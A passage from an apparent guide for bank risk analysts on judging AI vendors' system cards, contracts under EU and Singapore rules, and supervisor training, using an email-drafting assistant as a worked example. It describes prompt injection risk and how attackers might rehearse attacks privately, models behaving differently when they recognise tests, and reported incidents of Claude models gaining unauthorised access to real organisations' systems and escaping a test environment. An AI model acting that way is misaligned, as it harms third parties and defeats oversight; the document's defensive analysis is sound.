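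The other calculation is the chance that at least one attack succeeds. Each prompt injection has a 0.5% chance of success, and criminals make 200 attempts. The chance that all 200 fail is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If one email in 1,000 contains an attack, the bank receives two a day and reaches 200 in 100 days.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that each has a 0.5% chance of success whatever happened before, but often they are not. Suppose one attack text in 200 always works against the model and the others never do. A criminal who picks one text and sends it 200 times has only a 0.5% chance of success, because a text that fails once will fail every time, while a criminal who tries 200 different texts still has about a 63% chance.

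Independence can also fail in the attacker's favour. A criminal can subscribe to the same model, try texts privately until one works, and send the bank only that one. The vendor's instructions and filters may still stop it, because the criminal couldn't practise against them. But the bank shouldn't assume that the first attack it receives will be a random attempt.

The Opus 5 results show some sign of such dependence. The Space Lab gives a success rate of 0.2% for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, about 3.0% would succeed within 15 attempts, but only 2.0% did. Rounding cannot fully explain the difference. The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts keep failing in the hard ones. A bank would want to know whether reading email is one of the easier scenarios.

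### The developer as judge in its own case

Anthropic sells Opus 5.5, and it also chose most of the tests, ran them and wrote the report. APRA criticised Australian boards for relying on vendors' summaries. A system card has the same basic weakness, although it contains far more detail than a sales presentation.

Outside tests help a bank only if they cover the question it is asking. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, examined whether Opus 5.5 would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. It tested the model's capabilities on five tasks over ten business days, without payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR states that it did not attempt to assess the model's alignment. A hurried reader of Anthropic's launch announcement might think otherwise, because the announcement mentions pre-release testing by external evaluators, including Frontier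 Design and METR, in the sentence before it describes the model's record on Anthropic's own alignment audit. For the email assistant, the analyst should record that METR's test provides no independent evidence about the model's alignment.

OpenAI's prompt injection results show that an outside test can add useful information. On OpenAI's internal evaluation, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks. OpenAI uses its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train the model to resist attacks and to evaluate it, so the score may partly reflect practice against similar attacks. At a failure rate of 0.21%, the chance of at least one successful attack in 15 independent attempts would be about 3%. With Gray Swan's attacks, the figure was 8.5%. The tests are not directly comparable, but the analyst would be wise to plan with the higher figure.

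An honest developer can also get a system card wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. The company had started searching its records only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. It had published the Opus 4.6 card in February, months before it discovered this incident, so customers who read the card then could not have learned about it. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents independently.

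Even a developer's overall rating can change in a way that is easy to miss. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 described the alignment risk of Fable 5 as "very low". The September card for Opus 5.5, published after the first disclosures, calls the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low". An analyst who saw only the later card would find "low" reassuring and would not know that the company's earlier rating was better.

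The same companies also publish unfavorable results. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, when tested as an agent, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the evaluation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) puts the opening of the Astra card on a separate page for readers who want the main points. In the card's version of that opening, OpenAI admits that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Such admissions are more believable than claims of success because a company has little reason to invent them, but they don't prove that it has reported every bad result.

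Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI lists this among the limitations of its alignment results, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the limitation "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". A model can also mistake a real system for part of a test. In the January incident, Opus 4.6 attacked a real organisation's computer. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it answered 79% of the time that the computer was a target built for the exercise, and otherwise that it was a real machine but still part of the exercise.

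This problem is probably small for an assistant that drafts answers about fees, since there is no obvious reason for it to get fees right only when it is observed. It becomes more serious if the bank later lets the assistant act on its own. As a precaution, the analyst can have the assistant draft replies to live emails for two weeks while employees write their own, then compare its error rate with its rate on the 300 test emails.

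### The IMF's warning, and what a card can support

In the June 2026 IMF note, Adrian and colleagues warn that authorities and firms may underestimate capabilities that matter for financial stability if they rely too heavily on benchmark scores or "developer-provided certifications". One reason they give is that benchmarks become saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. For example, Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench, a set of security tasks, so the benchmark could not show how much more the model could do.

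Saturation affects tests that a bank might want to use. OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection evaluations from the Astra card because recent models had saturated them. These evaluations, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", sound relevant to an assistant connected to a mailbox. If the vendor shows the analyst an excellent score on a test like these, she may learn almost nothing from it, even if the score is accurate. A developer with no usable test left may fall back on its own judgement. The blogger thezvi complains in *Claude Opus 5* that this has happened with Anthropic's tests of how independently its models can work.

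The IMF economists also point out that governance of frontier AI remains largely voluntary and led by developers. They call system cards useful but no substitute for official, internationally coordinated oversight. Developers rate their models' risks themselves, against their own policies, which they can revise. The analyst should therefore not treat "below the threshold" as a safety certificate from a public authority.

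The IMF economists nevertheless used Anthropic's system card in their own account of Mythos Preview. They took from it benchmark scores, a report of an escape from a test environment, and the company's statement that it had not deliberately trained the model to have its cyber abilities.

This is consistent with their warning, because a system card is better evidence of what a model can do than of what it will not do. If Anthropic reports that a model broke out of a test environment, that shows it can happen. If no attack succeeds in 129 scenarios, an attack may still succeed in the next one. Similarly, Astra never attacked a forbidden target in one test, but OpenAI writes that this does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use.

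For the email assistant, the analyst can therefore learn from the cards that hidden instructions sometimes work and that data leaks are a realistic danger. The cards can also help her choose between versions from the same developer, if both were given the same test, and find out which safeguards to ask for. She cannot conclude from them that the assistant will be accurate or safe at her bank.

She should copy figures from the original wherever she can, because even careful official documents can give different ones. The IMF economists write that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the UK Institute's expert-level tasks, while the Bank for International Settlements gives 68.6%, though this gap would not change anyone's decision about the model.

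### Questions for the vendor and tests for the bank

The bank also needs information that falls outside a report on safety tests. The vendor promises uptime (the share of time the service works) in a contract, and no developer can report how a model performs on emails the developer has never seen. Data retention can differ between models from the same company. In *Claude Opus 5*, a forum thread by the user alvis, a commenter quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 5 has no data retention requirement for general access, and contrasts this with a 30-day requirement for Fable. The bank needs the retention policy for Opus 5.5 in writing, along with the vendor's own policy, since the vendor may keep emails longer than Anthropic does.

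| What the bank needs to know | Question for the vendor | Test the bank can run |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the service will be available | What uptime does the contract promise, and what replaces the model if Anthropic withdraws it? | Answer one day's emails without the assistant |
| Who keeps customers' emails | How long do the vendor, the cloud provider and Anthropic store them, and who can read them? | None, so the bank depends on contract terms and audits |
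| When the model changes | How much notice will the bank get, and how long can it stay on the old version? | Rerun the same 300 emails on the new version |
| Whether drafts are correct | What serious errors have other banks reported? | Grade drafts for 300 past emails |
| Whether hidden instructions work | Which filters check emails and attachments, and do they also cover rerouted emails? | Send 40 harmless emails with hidden instructions |
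| What happens when information is missing | Does the assistant tell the employee? | Disconnect the fee list and ask about 20 fees |

The analyst can organise these tests without AI training, but she needs colleagues who know the bank's products. They first agree on what counts as a serious error, such as a wrong fee, a promise the bank cannot keep or the disclosure of another customer's data. Two people grade each draft separately so that the result doesn't depend on one reader. Most of the 300 emails should be a random sample of recent ones. She also tests a group of difficult cases, such as complaints and letters from customers who mention self-harm, and reports their results separately because they would distort the overall error rate. Before using any past emails, she checks with the bank's privacy team that the vendor may receive them.

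The 40 attack emails are a weaker test than they look. Even if none of them worked, the true success rate could still be about 7%, and a bank employee is a less skilled attacker than a criminal. A successful attack is more informative than a failed one because it reveals a weakness the vendor has to fix.

### The completed assessment

The vendor's answers, the bank's test results and the decision below are invented. The entries on Opus 5.5 come from the executive summary of its system card, so the analyst lists the detailed figures as an open point.

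| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Drafts replies to customer emails. An employee checks and sends every reply. |
| Model | Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort, confirmed by the vendor. Some security-related emails go to Opus 4.8. |
| Main documents | Opus 5.5 card of 22 September 2026; GPT-6 Astra card as revised on 29 September. Copies saved. |
| Match with the tests | Partial. Anthropic's agent tests left out production safeguards. The product has the vendor's own filter and no Auto Mode, so the zero in 129 browser scenarios does not apply. |
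| Set aside | Weapons and AI research results. Cyber results passed to the security team. |
| Hidden instructions | **Medium risk.** Anthropic reports results similar to or better than Opus 5. In the bank's test, 2 of 40 attack emails changed the draft. |
| Unauthorised actions | **Low risk** while the assistant cannot send emails or open customer records. |
| False statements | **Medium risk.** No serious errors in 300 drafts, which still allows a rate of about 1%, or 20 drafts a day. With the fee list disconnected, 3 of 20 drafts stated a fee anyway. |
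| Independent evidence | None for this use. METR tested the model's effect on AI research. |
| Service terms | 99.5% uptime. The vendor deletes emails after 30 days and gives 30 days' notice of a new model. No answer yet on the cloud provider's storage. |
| Open points | Opus 5.5's own prompt injection figures, and the malicious instructions it is more likely to follow. How often emails go to Opus 4.8. |
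| Recommendation | Three-month trial with general enquiries, once the open points and the storage question are settled. No complaints, fraud reports or hardship cases. |
| Conditions | The vendor fixes the missing-fee fault before the trial. A filter removes account numbers and links from drafts. The bank plants 20 wrong drafts a month to check that employees catch them. |
| Assess again if | The vendor changes the model, its effort setting or its permissions, or employees report two serious errors in a week. |
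| Confidence | Moderate on accuracy, low on resistance to a skilled attacker. The bank should ask an outside tester before it lets the assistant send anything. |

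## What vendors can be asked to document

The analyst's assessment of the email assistant did not establish how often emails go to an older model or how long the cloud provider stores them. She can't find either answer in a system card, because both depend on the vendor's product and contracts. She has to ask for other documents, and it helps to know which ones someone is obliged to supply. The Ncontracts survey found that many firms struggle to get accurate documents from their vendors on time.

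### What the EU makes developers write down

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT to keep two sets of documents, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026. The first set covers how the developer trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation, and goes to authorities only on request. The second is for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. It must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The developer must also publish a summary of the training content.

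The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a form for recording most of this. Signing the code is optional, but a developer that relies on neither the code nor an official standard has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way. Each item on the form is marked with its intended readers.

| Information in the form | Authorities, on request | Companies building on the model |
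|---|---|---|
| Model name, versions and release dates | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or prohibited uses, and suitable types of AI system | Yes | Yes |
| Types and broad sources of training data, and how the developer cleaned it | Yes | Yes |
| Software and hardware needed to connect the model | No | Yes |
| How the developer trained the model, and why it made its main choices | Yes | No |
| How it looked for bias and unsuitable material in the data | Yes | No |
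| Computing power and energy used in training | Yes | No |

A non-specialist could use much of the information that companies receive. The recommended length on the form is about 200 words for intended uses and up to 300 for suitable types of AI system. If a developer wrote that its model should not quote binding prices, an analyst could check that against the vendor's brochure in five minutes. The entry on data sources is less useful because the developer mostly ticks boxes such as "web crawling" and "user data". A bank could not tell from those boxes whether the training data included anything like its own customers' emails.

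The form has no field for test results. Article 53 includes these in the documentation for authorities. The code covers further documentation for frontier models in a separate chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to the small number of developers with the most advanced models. A software vendor that builds on Claude can therefore learn from the form how long a document the model accepts, but not how often the model follows hidden instructions.

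However, a vendor can request further information that it needs to understand how the model will perform in its product, and developers that sign the code promise to supply it, normally within 14 days. The email assistant's vendor could request prompt injection results at the effort setting it sells. The developer would have to reply, though it might say that the figure is a trade secret or that the vendor does not need it.

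Signatories also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. If a customer complains in 2030 about a letter from 2026, the developer's documentation from that time should still exist.

### What a bank can claim when it buys a finished product

A bank that only buys a finished product has no right to the form. The developer's duty is only to companies that build the model into an AI system, such as the email assistant's vendor. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*, which lists the minimum contents, has the same limit in its title. The bank is a user, which the Act calls a "deployer".

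If the bank's own programmers connect Claude to the mailbox and the bank runs the resulting assistant under its own name, the bank becomes the provider of an AI system and can then ask the developer for documents directly. It also takes on a provider's legal duties, so a bank should not do this just to get the documents.

The Act will require more documentation for buyers when the use is high-risk, which includes assessing a person's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance. Once the rules for these uses apply, the supplier of a finished system will have to provide instructions that cover its accuracy and known limits. An assistant that drafts replies about fees would not normally count as high-risk.

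For other products, the bank can use its contract to make the vendor ask the developer on its behalf. Article 53 does not require the vendor to have a contract with the developer, so this should also work when the vendor buys the model through a cloud platform. But recipients must keep the information confidential, and the vendor may refuse to forward the form. It could still confirm individual facts in writing, such as the exact model, the uses the developer advises against, and the date of the latest documentation.

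A supervisor may be able to see more of a developer's documents than the bank can. For high-risk AI used by financial firms, the Act normally makes the financial supervisor the responsible authority. The supervisor can request the developer's documents through the AI Office if it states a legal basis and asks only for what is strictly necessary. An examiner looking into a lending model could use such a request to learn how the developer searched its training data for bias. She would need a colleague who could judge whether the search was adequate, and she could not simply pass the document to the bank.

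### Contract and audit rights under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to include certain terms in their contracts with technology vendors, whether or not the product uses AI. Under Article 30, every contract must describe the service, specify where the vendor processes and stores data, set service levels, and provide for the return of data when the contract ends. The vendor must also help if an incident occurs, either free or at a price agreed beforehand. The analyst would learn from these terms where customers' emails go, but she would still need to add a term on how long each company keeps them.

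If the service supports a "critical or important function", the contract must also require the vendor to maintain and test contingency plans, report developments that could seriously affect the service, and keep supplying it for a transition period while the bank moves elsewhere. The bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor must also have rights of access, inspection and audit.

The bank decides which functions are critical by asking whether a failure would seriously damage its finances, its services or its compliance with the law. Employees can answer emails without the assistant for a few weeks, so the bank would probably not call it critical, and DORA would not then require an audit right. An AI system that approves insurance claims is more likely to be critical. Some firms may be tempted to classify a product as non-critical to save work, but they would give up their best means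 of checking the vendor.

An audit can settle questions that the vendor has avoided. Suppose the bank has negotiated the right to audit the assistant, and its auditor finds in the October logs that 1,900 of 60,000 emails, or about 3%, were rerouted to the older model. That result is easy to understand. The auditor cannot inspect the model itself, because the vendor does not have the weights.

Further EU rules from 2025 require vendors to obtain similar access rights from subcontractors that support critical functions, which could include an AI developer. An auditor given access to the developer would still need to know how to examine a model. DORA requires banks to check that their auditors have suitable skills when a service is technically complex.

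DORA also does not always require a vendor to report a new model version. The vendor has to report changes that could prevent it from meeting agreed service levels. If those levels cover only uptime and speed, it need not report a new model that meets them but invents more fees. The bank's contract should therefore require notice of new model versions, changes of effort setting and new rerouting rules.

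### Guidance from the US Treasury and Singapore

In the United States, the most detailed list of what a bank should be able to show is the industry-developed Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the Treasury released in February 2026. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports in *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* that more than 100 financial institutions helped develop the framework, together with an industry council and the Cyber Risk Institute. It contains 230 control objectives, which are results that a firm's controls should achieve. Some concern vendors, and many specify who should be responsible and what evidence an auditor or examiner would expect.

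The framework adapts a general one that the US standards institute NIST published in 2023. According to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*, a firm first completes a questionnaire on how far it has adopted AI, and its answers determine which controls it should consider. A bank with one chatbot can therefore start with part of the list. If collecting the evidence took half a day per objective, the full list of 230 would take one person about 115 working days.

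TCS's *Govern, Map, Measure, and Manage* describes the framework as voluntary, so vendors don't have to supply anything under it and the bank has to collect the evidence itself. The framework can still help a bank without AI specialists decide what to ask for. It may also have some influence in examinations, since Lowenstein Sandler expects state regulators to use such guidance to identify good practice.

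Singapore's guidelines are firmer about what happens when a vendor's answers are inadequate. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's banks and insurers, issued them on 7 October 2026 after a consultation that began in November 2025. They apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. Firms remain accountable for AI that others develop or operate for them, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

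The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that before using a vendor's AI, a firm should consider how transparent and explainable the model is and what the firm would do if it behaved unexpectedly. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* adds that firms should obtain adequate assurance from vendors and introduce compensating controls where that assurance falls short. If the risk is still too high, they should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. For example, a bank whose vendor won't explain how it filters attachments could stop the AI assistant from reading them, a decision an analyst can make without AI training.

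Firms have plenty of time to meet MAS's guidelines. MAS had proposed a 12-month transition, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*, but the final guidelines take effect in two phases. Board oversight, the inventory of AI and the rating of each use come first, in October 2027. The expectations on vendors follow in October 2028, when firms will probably be using quite different models. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents. Meanwhile, firms can use a toolkit that 24 banks, insurers and other companies wrote with MAS. It was published in March 2026, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026).

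Basic policies are enough where poor performance is unlikely to cause serious harm, and The Straits Times includes drafting and proofreading emails among its examples. A bank should still judge its email assistant by the harm it could cause, because the analyst's tests could not rule out serious errors, such as a wrong fee.

| Document | Who has to supply it | Who receives it | Can a non-specialist use it? |
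|---|---|---|---|
| EU form, part for companies | Developer | Companies building on the model | Mostly |
| EU form and evaluation results for authorities | Developer, on request | AI Office and, through it, national authorities | Only in part |
| EU summary of training content | Developer | The public | Yes, but it contains little a bank needs |
| Contract terms under DORA | Vendor, once it has signed | EU banks and insurers | Yes |
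| Audit report under DORA | The firm's auditor, with the vendor's cooperation | The firm and its supervisor | The findings, but not the testing |
| Evidence for the Treasury-backed framework | Nobody; a firm can choose to compile it | The firm's auditors and examiners | Yes, with enough time |
| Vendor assurance under Singapore's guidelines | The firm has to obtain it; the vendor can refuse | The firm | In part |

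### Proposals for better documents

System cards are hard to compare because each developer chooses its own headings and tests. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the open-source software company Red Hat, proposes a standard card that software can read.

Their card describes the whole product, which suits a bank better than a card about the model alone. It lists the components, the data flows between them, the model versions, the safeguards, every fault the company has fixed, and the known hazards, with the probability that each occurs for a given input. Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that the risk in an assistant that looks up documents often depends more on who can access its database and what it keeps in temporary storage than on the underlying model. The analyst's question about stored emails concerns this kind of risk.

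Each hazard gets a number, much as known software flaws do. In one example, users of a health chatbot get dangerous medical advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The company numbers the hazard ASH-2025-0142, tightens a filter, and instructs the chatbot to refer such questions to a doctor. It then publishes version 1.3 of the card, which lists the hazard and the fix. A bank using the chatbot could see what had gone wrong, when the company fixed it, and which version contains the fix.

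Because software can read the card, a bank could check 300 vendors overnight. It could block an update if the card lists no security contact or if a hazard has no recorded safeguard. It could also set an alert for changes to the model's name, to catch unannounced upgrades that an annual review misses. An analyst with no knowledge of AI could use these alerts if a specialist had set the rules.

The proposal is at an early stage, with sample code and a draft format. No central body assigns the hazard numbers, so Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest that companies number their own hazards for now, though they admit this could cause overlaps and confusion. The hosting platform and the design of any agents are optional entries, though a bank would want both. The company also writes its own card, so a hazard may be missing either because it does not exist or because the company has not looked for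 it.

Independent scoring avoids that last problem, at least for what developers promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies in which 12 developers set their capability thresholds. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary) on each criterion, and "we will" earned more than "we may consider". One researcher scored each criterion, then two others reviewed all the scores.

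Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA each 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. A policy that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could improve a lot by copying one another.

The overall score is the average of four parts. Anthropic got 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance. Its lead over OpenAI is too small to matter in practice. If the 65 criteria counted equally, raising one from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to the total, so scoring OpenAI slightly more generously on three criteria could have reversed the order. Anthropic has also since replaced the version that Stelling and colleagues scored.

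The details are more useful to a bank than the ranking. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero for involving internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Either omission would startle an examiner who found it at a bank. The analyst can ask the developer, through the vendor if necessary, who has the power to stop a release and whom that person reports to. Because this is a question about governance, she can judge the answer as well as anyone.

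The scores measure written promises, and a company may do less or more than it promised. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results. Other assessments produce different rankings. AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the written policies, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind their study, helped G42 write its policy.

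California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published policy, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. This may discourage developers from making precise commitments, because a promise that they "may consider" a pause is hard to break.

### A small bank behind a cloud reseller

A small bank may ask good questions and get no answers. Suppose a bank with 80 employees pays €24,000 a year for the email assistant. The vendor has 400 customers and buys the model through a cloud company, which resells it for the developer. The bank asks how much notice it will get of a new model. The vendor refers it to the cloud company's standard terms, and the cloud company refers it to those of the developer, which does not know that the bank uses its model.

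A bank may not get the answers it needs even if nobody in the supply chain is hiding anything. Suppose a bank pays a vendor €24,000 a year and sends it the bank's own questionnaire. If answering it properly takes 60 hours at €100 an hour, it costs the vendor €6,000, a quarter of what the bank pays in a year. The vendor will probably send its brochure instead. A bank that pays €2 million a year will get a meeting with the vendor's engineers.

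DORA strengthens a small bank's bargaining position because every bank and insurer in the EU has to ask vendors for the same basic terms. A vendor that refuses would lose all those customers, so it has a reason to offer the terms as standard. But DORA doesn't specify how thoroughly a vendor must answer a question about prompt injection, and it doesn't help small banks outside the EU.

Shared questionnaires can save vendors time and give banks more careful answers. If 40 banks each send a vendor 80 questions and it spends ten minutes on each, it needs 533 hours to produce hurried answers. With one shared list of 100 questions, it could spend two hours on each and need only 200 hours. Cloud companies already use shared questionnaires. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a standard one on security, and vendors can post their answers in a public register.

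A vendor asked "Do you test for prompt injection?" will probably just say yes. It is better to ask how many attacks the vendor tried, against which model version, on what date, and how many worked. If banks share a questionnaire, an expert has to write that question only once for all of them to benefit. But a shared questionnaire can't cover how each bank has set up the product, and nobody has checked the vendor's answers. If the vendor is wrong about how long it stores emails, every bank that relies on its answer will repeat the mistake to its supervisor.

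Firms can check the answers through a pooled audit. The detailed rules under DORA let firms audit a vendor jointly and use certificates, but firms should not rely on certificates alone for critical functions. Suppose a thorough audit with two AI specialists costs €100,000. No bank would pay that to check a €24,000 product, but 40 banks could split it for €2,500 each. They would have to agree on the scope, and each would need an audit right in its own contract. The report would also start to go out of date as soon as the vendor changed the model, so the banks should agree in advance on a short repeat test after each change.

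Acting together gives the banks more leverage over the vendor than over the developer. The 40 banks pay the vendor a total of €960,000 a year, which is a tenth of its revenue if all its customers pay the same. But the vendor's entire business is a negligible share of a large developer's revenue. The banks are more likely to get the developer's information through the vendor's rights under the AI Act, or from a supervisor with powers over the developer, than by threatening to leave.

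### Why developers withhold detail

Sidhpurwala and colleagues discuss the main reasons developers give for limiting what they document. Developers' data and methods are part of their competitive advantage. A detailed list of weaknesses could help attackers, and customers or courts might treat a documented risk as an admission of negligence. Keeping the documents current also takes engineers' time.

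The competition argument against disclosure is strongest for training data. Sidhpurwala and colleagues accept that a carefully assembled data set can be valuable and deserves protection, but they add that companies classify far too much as secret, since most training data comes from public sources. The dispute matters less to a bank, which mainly wants to know the model version, the storage period, the notice it will get and the test results. A competitor could do little with most of this information.

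Vendors have a stronger case for secrecy when they cite security. If a vendor published the exact rules of its email filter, a criminal could write an attack that passes them. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose publishing the design, the test methods and the general hazards, and sharing the details of attacks only with trusted parties. They point to open-source software, where publishing the code led to faster repairs. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can often repair a software flaw completely. A developer that trains a model to resist one hidden instruction may leave it open to a slightly different one. A bank can usually manage without the details of attacks. For example, it can judge its exposure from a report that 3 of 500 attacks worked last month, which would be almost useless to a criminal.

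Developers' fear that documentation will expose them to liability is harder to address with a better format. Stelling and colleagues reply that this exposure is the kind of accountability the policies are supposed to provide. That is fair, but it is unlikely to persuade a developer's lawyers. A confidentiality agreement may help, although small banks will find it hard to negotiate one. Automation can reduce the work of updating documents, but someone still has to decide what to disclose.

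The table applies these documents to the email assistant. To answer the last three questions in the table, the bank has to test the product itself or pay someone else to do it.

| Question | Document that answers it | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and version is in the product? | Vendor's written confirmation | The model that rerouted emails go to |
| Which uses does the developer advise against? | EU form, part for companies | The bank needs the vendor to pass it on |
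| Where are customers' emails, and for how long? | Contract terms under DORA | The storage period, unless the bank adds it |
| What happens if the developer withdraws the model? | Contingency and exit plans under DORA | Required only for critical functions |
| How much notice comes before a new model? | Contract | Usually absent unless the bank asks |
| How often do hidden instructions work on the model? | System card | Results for the vendor's settings and filters |
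| How often do emails go to an older model? | Vendor's logs, through an audit or regular report | An audit right for non-critical uses |
| Who at the developer can stop a release? | Developer's safety policy | Often not stated |
| How many drafts will be wrong at this bank? | None | |
| Would a skilled attacker get past the vendor's filters? | None, unless a pooled audit tested them | |
| Will the next version be as accurate on this bank's emails? | None | |

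## Training and shared expertise

A bank cannot learn from a vendor's documents how many of the emails AI drafts for it will be wrong. It needs someone to design a test for that and someone else to judge whether the test was good enough. An institution without such people can train its existing staff, share experts with other organisations, or hire specialists.

### What each role needs to be able to do

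A director needs much less technical knowledge than a model validator, so a single AI course for everyone will suit neither. This table gives examples of questions that could be used in a short test for each role.

| Role | What the person must be able to do | Test question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Challenge a proposal and decide how much risk to accept | An AI tool wrongly refused 100 of 10,000 claims last year. What do you ask next? | What those customers lost, whether the firm has paid them since, and who did the counting |
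| Third-party risk analyst | Match a vendor's documents to the product | A system card reports a test with a filter switched on, but our product has no filter. Can we use the result? | No. Ask the vendor for a result without the filter, or run a test |
| Model validator | Design a test and know what its result can support | How many drafts must we check without finding an error before we can say the error rate is below 0.5%? | About 600, picked at random from real emails |
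| Examiner | Judge one firm's evidence against another's | Bank A tried 20 prompt injections and Bank B tried 2,000. None worked. Are the banks equally safe? | We can't tell. The true success rate could be 14% at A but only about 0.15% at B, and it matters who wrote the attacks |

Only the validator has to be able to run the model. The other three need to recognise a weak test, which is easier to teach. But if the firm has no validator and has not hired one from outside, the others will have no test to judge.

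### Courses, attendance and skill

Supervisors can send their staff to several training bodies. The Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) that published the paper by Crisanto and colleagues, offers seminars and online tutorials to supervisors worldwide. The European Commission, with the European Supervisory Authorities, set up the EU Supervisory Digital Finance Academy to teach national supervisors about new technology, including AI. The Toronto Centre, a Canadian non-profit, mainly trains officials from poorer countries. The Cambridge SupTech Lab teaches supervisors to use technology, but not to assess a bank's AI.

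The Toronto Centre has trained tens of thousands of officials since 1998, but that figure measures attendance, not whether an examiner who took a course can now spot a bad test. People easily confuse the two. In *Opening remarks* at a Hong Kong seminar, Yuen (2026), deputy chief executive of the city's banking supervisor, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), took the strong turnout at an earlier AI session as a sign that the industry understands that technology is changing. That turnout is reasonable evidence that bankers think AI matters, which is roughly what he claimed, but attendees might still have failed every question in the table.

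Legal duties have a similar weakness. In the EU, DORA requires board members to keep their knowledge of technology risk up to date, including through regular training. In its original form, the EU's AI Act required firms that use AI to take measures to give their staff sufficient AI literacy from February 2025. Neither law prescribes an exam. In the United Kingdom, *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* calls for boards with "sufficient understanding of frontier AI risks" but does not define "sufficient". A firm could therefore give its supervisor certificates from a one-hour video as evidence of its directors' training.

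Singapore's expectation is easier to check because it gives boards a task. According to The Business Times, boards there must examine whether their firm governs its own use of AI tools properly and where AI could strengthen its defences. An examiner can ask to see that review and read what the directors asked.

Testing whether a course improves examiners' skills would take little staff time. Suppose an authority plans to train 60 examiners and picks 30 at random to go first. Once those 30 have finished, all 60 spend two hours reviewing the same bank report on a chatbot test, in which the trainers have hidden five weaknesses. If the trained examiners find four on average and the others find two, the course probably worked. The authority can repeat the exercise with a new report six months later to see how much the examiners remember. Each round would take 120 hours of staff time, or about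 16 working days.

Sending 200 examiners on a two-day course takes 400 working days, nearly two people's work for a year, plus any fees. If 15% leave each year, only about 61% of those who took the course will still be there after three years.

Training content also goes out of date. Crisanto and colleagues report an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete reliably has been doubling about every 4.7 months. On that trend, 18 months after a trainer writes a case study about a model that can manage a two-hour task, the newest models could manage tasks of about 28 hours. Examiners taught from that case study would have a badly outdated idea of what attackers can do. Its lessons about sample sizes would still be right, so a course should spend most of its time on how to judge evidence and leave news about models to a source updated monthly.

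### Industry groups in Britain and Asia

Several countries have set up groups in which firms and authorities share what they know. The oldest of those described here is the UK's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG). A Bank of England director co-chairs it with the head of resilience at UK Finance, the banks' trade association. It aims to include at least eight banks, four market infrastructures (companies such as exchanges and payment systems) and two insurers, as well as the authorities.

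| Group | Who belongs | Frontier AI developers among the members | What other firms get |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMORG, UK | Banks, market infrastructures, insurers and authorities | None in the planned core membership | Voluntary guidance and a webinar |
| Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, UK | Systemically important banks and market infrastructures, and authorities | None named | Short articles |
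| Task Force on A.I.-Driven Cyber Risks, Hong Kong | Financial firms, authorities, government departments and cyber experts | Not specified | A promise of key findings |
| AI-Driven Cyber and Technology Risk Taskforce, Singapore | The supervisor, the banking association, three banks, the stock exchange and two companies that run payment or computer services | None | Guidance, once the group has written it |
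| Working group, Japan | 36 organisations, including banks, trade associations and technology companies | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft | A list of nine measures |

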